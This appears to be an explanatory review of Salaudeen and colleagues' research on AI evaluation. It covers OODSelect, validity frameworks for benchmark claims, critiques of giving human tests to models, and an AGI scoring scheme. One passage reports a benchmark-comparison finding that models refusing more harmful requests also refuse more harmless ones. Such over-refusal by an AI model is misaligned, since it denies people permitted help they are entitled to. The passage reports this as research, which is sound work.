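Here $s$ is the list of weights, $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ contains the models' in-distribution accuracies, and $\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}$ contains their accuracies on the selected examples. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the total weight close to $S$. Before computing the correlation, Salaudeen and colleagues rescale the accuracies so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

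They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They trained the chest X-ray models to detect abnormal findings on four collections and tested them on a fifth from another institution. The Camelyon data are tissue slides that may show cancer, with slides from two hospitals used for testing. CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not. The rank correlation in the last column compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

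| Test data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
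| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that the rank correlations do not change their conclusions. That is fair for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation is positive in the largest subsets for PACS and hospital 5. For hospital 5, the correlation is negative on both measures in a smaller subset of 15,000 slides. PACS provides little evidence either way, and they warn that such small selections may not be informative.

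An algorithm that searches thousands of examples for a bad subset might find one by chance. The held-out models in step 4 are the best protection against this, since a coincidence in the answers of one group of models should not recur in another. The researchers also ran the X-ray search on some families of architecture and checked the result on others. The negative correlation weakened but remained. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets chosen at different sizes overlapped more than they would by chance.

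Another control used the examples that the most models got wrong, to check that OODSelect wasn't just collecting hard cases. With 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was −0.44 for these examples and −0.98 for those selected by OODSelect. Wrong labels could still be part of the explanation. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, which is the pattern OODSelect is designed to find.

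The held-out models were also tested on the same images, so the controls do not show that new images of a recognizable kind would cause the same trouble. The best evidence that they might comes from the X-rays, where models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. For the natural photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers included frost, motion blur and extreme close-ups, but the method did not give consistent results.

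Ghassemi told MIT EECS, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for "6-75 percent of the new data". That describes average accuracy over a subset, and many individual examples in it may be harmless. In the earlier illustration, the number of correct answers on the 300 misleading images and 400 of the ordinary ones together falls from 460 to 450. Those 700 images form a "negative" subset that makes up 70% of the test set, although only 30% of the images are misleading. The X-ray result therefore means that the strong positive correlation depends on 23% of patients, not that better models fail the other 77%.

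The proceedings version is slightly more cautious than the preprint. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of examples, but in the proceedings abstract they wrote that it "can be".

The result's implications for newer systems are less clear. The main experiments used image models from AlexNet to Vision Transformers and language models from BERT to GPT-2, all trained on the benchmark's own training data. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which learn from large collections of captioned images, without training them on the benchmark's data. These models' correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence of robustness. The benchmark's training and test images may both be unfamiliar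 to such a model, or it may have already learned from both, since many of the datasets are public.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on every new benchmark of this kind. They have released their code and subsets so that others do not have to train thousands of models again. A hospital would find OODSelect harder to use as an early warning, because the search needs correct diagnoses for the hospital's own patients.

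## Measuring AI capabilities: validity, human tests and the definition of AGI

ImageNot and OODSelect deal with accuracy on tasks that anyone can check, such as naming what a picture shows. Developers of language models often use a score on a set of questions to claim that a model can "reason", which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding how much of such a claim a score supports. Salaudeen and Anka Reuel of Stanford contributed equally, and Angelina Wang of Cornell Tech and Koyejo were the senior authors.

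### From a score to a claim

An evaluator who uses the method decides what the claim is about, states the claim explicitly, gathers evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports it. A claim can be about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, or about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in an algebra textbook.

The forms of validity come from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits through tests. For each form, the table gives a definition and an example of how to check the claim that a high score in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, shows an ability to reason.

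| Form of validity | Definition | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant material | Do the problems call for every kind of reasoning in the claim? |
| Criterion | Scores match an accepted outside standard | See the next two rows |
| Criterion: predictive | Scores forecast later results | Do high scorers go on to do well at other work that takes reasoning? |
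| Criterion: concurrent | Scores agree with an accepted test taken under the same conditions | Do scores agree with an established reasoning exam? |
| Construct | The test measures the intended trait and nothing else | See the next three rows |
| Construct: structural | The parts of the test relate to one another as the parts of the trait should | Do the problems group into the expected subskills? |
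| Construct: convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same trait | Do scores agree with experts' ratings of the model's reasoning? |
| Construct: discriminant | Scores differ from measures of other traits | Do scores differ from measures of memorization? |
| External | The result holds in other settings | Does the model do as well when the format changes? |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Does the pursuit of olympiad scores draw research away from other skills? |

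Content and external validity matter most for a claim about exactly what the test measured. A claim about a different criterion also needs criterion validity, and a claim about a construct needs all five main forms. Many psychometricians treat the other forms as aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate, so a test can be valid for predicting exam results even if nobody knows which trait it measures.

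Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. The narrowest claim is that it is good at olympiad problems. With only 20 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The problems might also leave out a topic, or the system might have seen the answers in training. An evaluator can address all three concerns by testing the system on more problems, including new ones.

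To support the broader claim that the system has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning, the evaluator also has to rule out that the system recognized types of problem it had practiced in training. Salaudeen and colleagues add that olympiad problems provide little evidence about common sense, adaptability or metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which they count as parts of human reasoning.

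They argue that a wider gap between test and claim needs stronger evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 90% of systems with olympiad skill would solve at least 15 problems, as would 90% of systems with general mathematical reasoning. Only 5% of systems without olympiad skill would do so, through luck or leaked answers, but 45% of systems without general mathematical reasoning would, because many have practiced on olympiad problems. If each claim starts at even odds, a score of at least 15 raises the probability that a system has olympiad skill to 95%, but the probability that it has general mathematical reasoning to only 67%. Raising the second probability to 95% requires further evidence that is nine times as likely if the system has general mathematical reasoning as if it does not.

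Models may still be able to reason mathematically, and other evidence, such as original proofs, could support that claim. A test can still be useful even if it doesn't support the broadest claim made from it. Salaudeen and colleagues also want the standard of evidence to rise with the possible harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage needs more support than one about puzzle games.

The validity of benchmarks also matters to policymakers, because the European Union's AI Act lists them among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. In their 2025 policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen and colleagues ask policymakers to demand evidence that fits a claim before acting on it in regulation, funding or deployment, and to work with developers and researchers on defining and reporting evaluations more rigorously. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level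 multiple-choice science questions, which they say people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

Salaudeen co-wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* with nine others (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws on safety testing in fields such as transport and medicine to argue that AI tests should track performance in real use, improve over time and have institutions to support them. It also proposes monitoring systems after release, which could show, for example, that users misunderstand code that works.

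### The case against human tests

Many developers and researchers give language models tests written for people, such as law exams, IQ tests and personality questionnaires. "Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" (2025), by Sühr, Dorner, Salaudeen and two others, argues against reading the results as evidence of human traits. It compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

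Their argument has five premises:

1. A psychological test is an instrument calibrated to a population. Its designers choose the questions and interpret the scores using answers from a sample of people, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
2. A score keeps its meaning in another population only if the questions work the same way there.
3. Language models are outside the original population, so researchers have to check this before they interpret the scores. In an earlier study, Sühr and others found that models' answers to personality questions did not vary together in the way that people's answers do.
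4. A model's score can resemble a person's for reasons unrelated to the trait.
5. Some human traits may not be well defined for models. Psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave.

They conclude that a model's score on a human test is not, by itself, good evidence that the model has the trait the test measures in people. They recommend that researchers identify the traits on which models differ and build tests for those.

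The second premise has a mathematical form. For question $i$,

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ is the answer, $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the link between the answer and the trait. The questions have *measurement invariance* if the distribution of answers at a given level of the trait is the same in every group $g$:

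$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

A person and a model with the same level of extraversion would then be equally likely to give any particular answer. Researchers can test this by comparing loadings estimated separately from human and model answers.

A questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose it contains "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with the second item scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, human averages on five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look like an ordinary person's.

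The argument is stronger for personality tests than for tests of ability. A model that agrees with "I am talkative" may not talk much, whereas solving an equation directly demonstrates the ability being tested. *Measurement to Meaning* would call "this model answers bar exam questions correctly" a claim about a criterion, and that claim doesn't require invariance between people and models. Invariance matters when someone then infers that the model would make a competent lawyer. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people can be informative, so their conclusion is narrower than their paper's title suggests.

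Better tests are also hard to build. Calibration requires a representative sample, and it is unclear what that would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from the same few originals. One advantage of models as test subjects is that researchers can change a model's training or the wording of a question and observe the effect directly.

### A human standard for AGI

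Three months after the first version of that paper, Salaudeen was listed as one of 33 authors on *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which adapts human tests to measure AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrower ones such as induction. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that can do everything on the list scores 100%. They specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, and people grade the systems by hand. Their 2025 results for two OpenAI models were:

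| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so a test limited to those subjects would have made it look close to AGI. It scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. They recommend reporting the whole profile, and concede that other weightings could be reasonable. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's score to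 63%.

The two papers are compatible if the AGI score is only a standard of performance. Human performance then sets the level to reach, and we can test whether a model recalls a story after a delay without assuming that it remembers the way a person does.

But Hendrycks and colleagues also ask whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people, and they discount workarounds, such as keeping a long text in view to make up for missing long-term memory. They therefore care about how a model succeeds, and a task that isolates memory in a person may not isolate it in a model. On this reading the papers do conflict, because the score needs the validation that Sühr and colleagues say is missing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also leaves open whether the adapted tasks measure the same property in machines, and holds that the theory's validation on humans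 cannot answer that question.

Salaudeen is listed as an author on both papers, but he may not agree with everything in either. His own statements are closer to the case against human tests. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), he says AI models may well have "a very different set of behavior-explaining traits than humans". He also objects to imposing human traits on them "without a scientific basis to do so".

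### Testing validity on data

*Measurement to Meaning* gives evaluators questions to ask, but its ratings of how well the evidence supports a claim are subjective. Kearns (2025) argues that judgments about construct validity need formal statistical models, in an Oxford master's thesis posted in 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns presents these models as a way to answer Salaudeen and others' call for more valid benchmarks, and doesn't reject their framework.

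Factor analysis is the standard tool for looking for a few hidden capabilities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. It uses much the same equation as the personality test, with benchmarks in place of questions and AI models in place of people. Kearns applied it to 4,395 models on a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This factor tracked the models' size, so the apparent general ability may largely have been a proxy for size.

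Once Kearns built size into the analysis, three main factors emerged. Kearns interpreted them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning and common-sense judgment, and keeping track of many steps. This version predicted performance on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a leading alternative (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

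Kearns also warns against applying Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory directly to language models. He cites Ilić and Gignac, who tried in 2024 to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into abilities from the theory. They could not get an acceptable fit, and instead found one general factor and another that combined knowledge with reading and writing. This suggests that abilities which are separate in people may not be separate in models, though it does not refute *A Definition of AGI*, which uses different tasks.

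Desai and colleagues found something similar when they compared 56 benchmarks. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks from the same category did. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. The scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept they were meant to measure did. Refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal benchmarks, as the designers of over-refusal tests had intended.

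*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) asks whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything distinct. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations, each scored on the same 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu predicted each economic score from the other benchmarks, several factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. With some prediction methods, the simple average did better. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should name the test it passed.

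These three studies, none of which Salaudeen co-authored, bear on his olympiad example. If scores on most benchmarks rise together, a model that beats others at mathematics will probably beat them in other areas too, so its mathematics score is weak evidence of a separate trait called mathematical reasoning. Scores on mathematics tests would support the existence of that trait only if they agreed more closely with one another than with scores on tests of other subjects, such as geography trivia.

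### The current agenda

Salaudeen's site lists valid measurement first among his three research themes, and the other two deal with changing data. Under the measurement theme, he says he develops measurements of "AI-specific latent traits", meaning hidden traits that need not match human ones.

His work in 2026 includes the April seminar at Illinois and a journal version of *ImageNot*, which his site listed as forthcoming. In May, Sühr and colleagues revised their paper arguing against the use of human tests to evaluate AI.

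Salaudeen organized a workshop at Stanford with Koyejo, Wang and others on what AI benchmarks actually measure. Stanford HAI reported on it in February 2026. In one exercise, participants walked to different parts of the room to show how much they agreed with deliberately provocative statements. There was almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in AI, or on whether it exists as a core property of AI systems.

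Salaudeen used two terms from psychometrics to explain this kind of confusion. The *jingle fallacy* is treating different things as the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is treating related things as different because their names differ. The results from Desai and colleagues may include both. Bias benchmarks that rank models differently may have little in common except the word "bias", while "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks may measure much the same thing.

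Salaudeen gives the example of describing as "reasoning" or "common sense" what is more likely pattern recognition or statistical inference. This example is open to dispute, because people who disagree about what reasoning is are unlikely to agree that pattern recognition falls short of it.

The *AI Construct Lexis* is meant to organize these terms. It is modeled on the Cognitive Atlas, a collaborative reference on the concepts of cognitive science. A catalog can list rival definitions of "reasoning" without choosing between them, but connecting each definition to tests and to the behavior it should predict will be harder. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge in *Measurement to Meaning* that no explicit network of such connections exists yet for AI.
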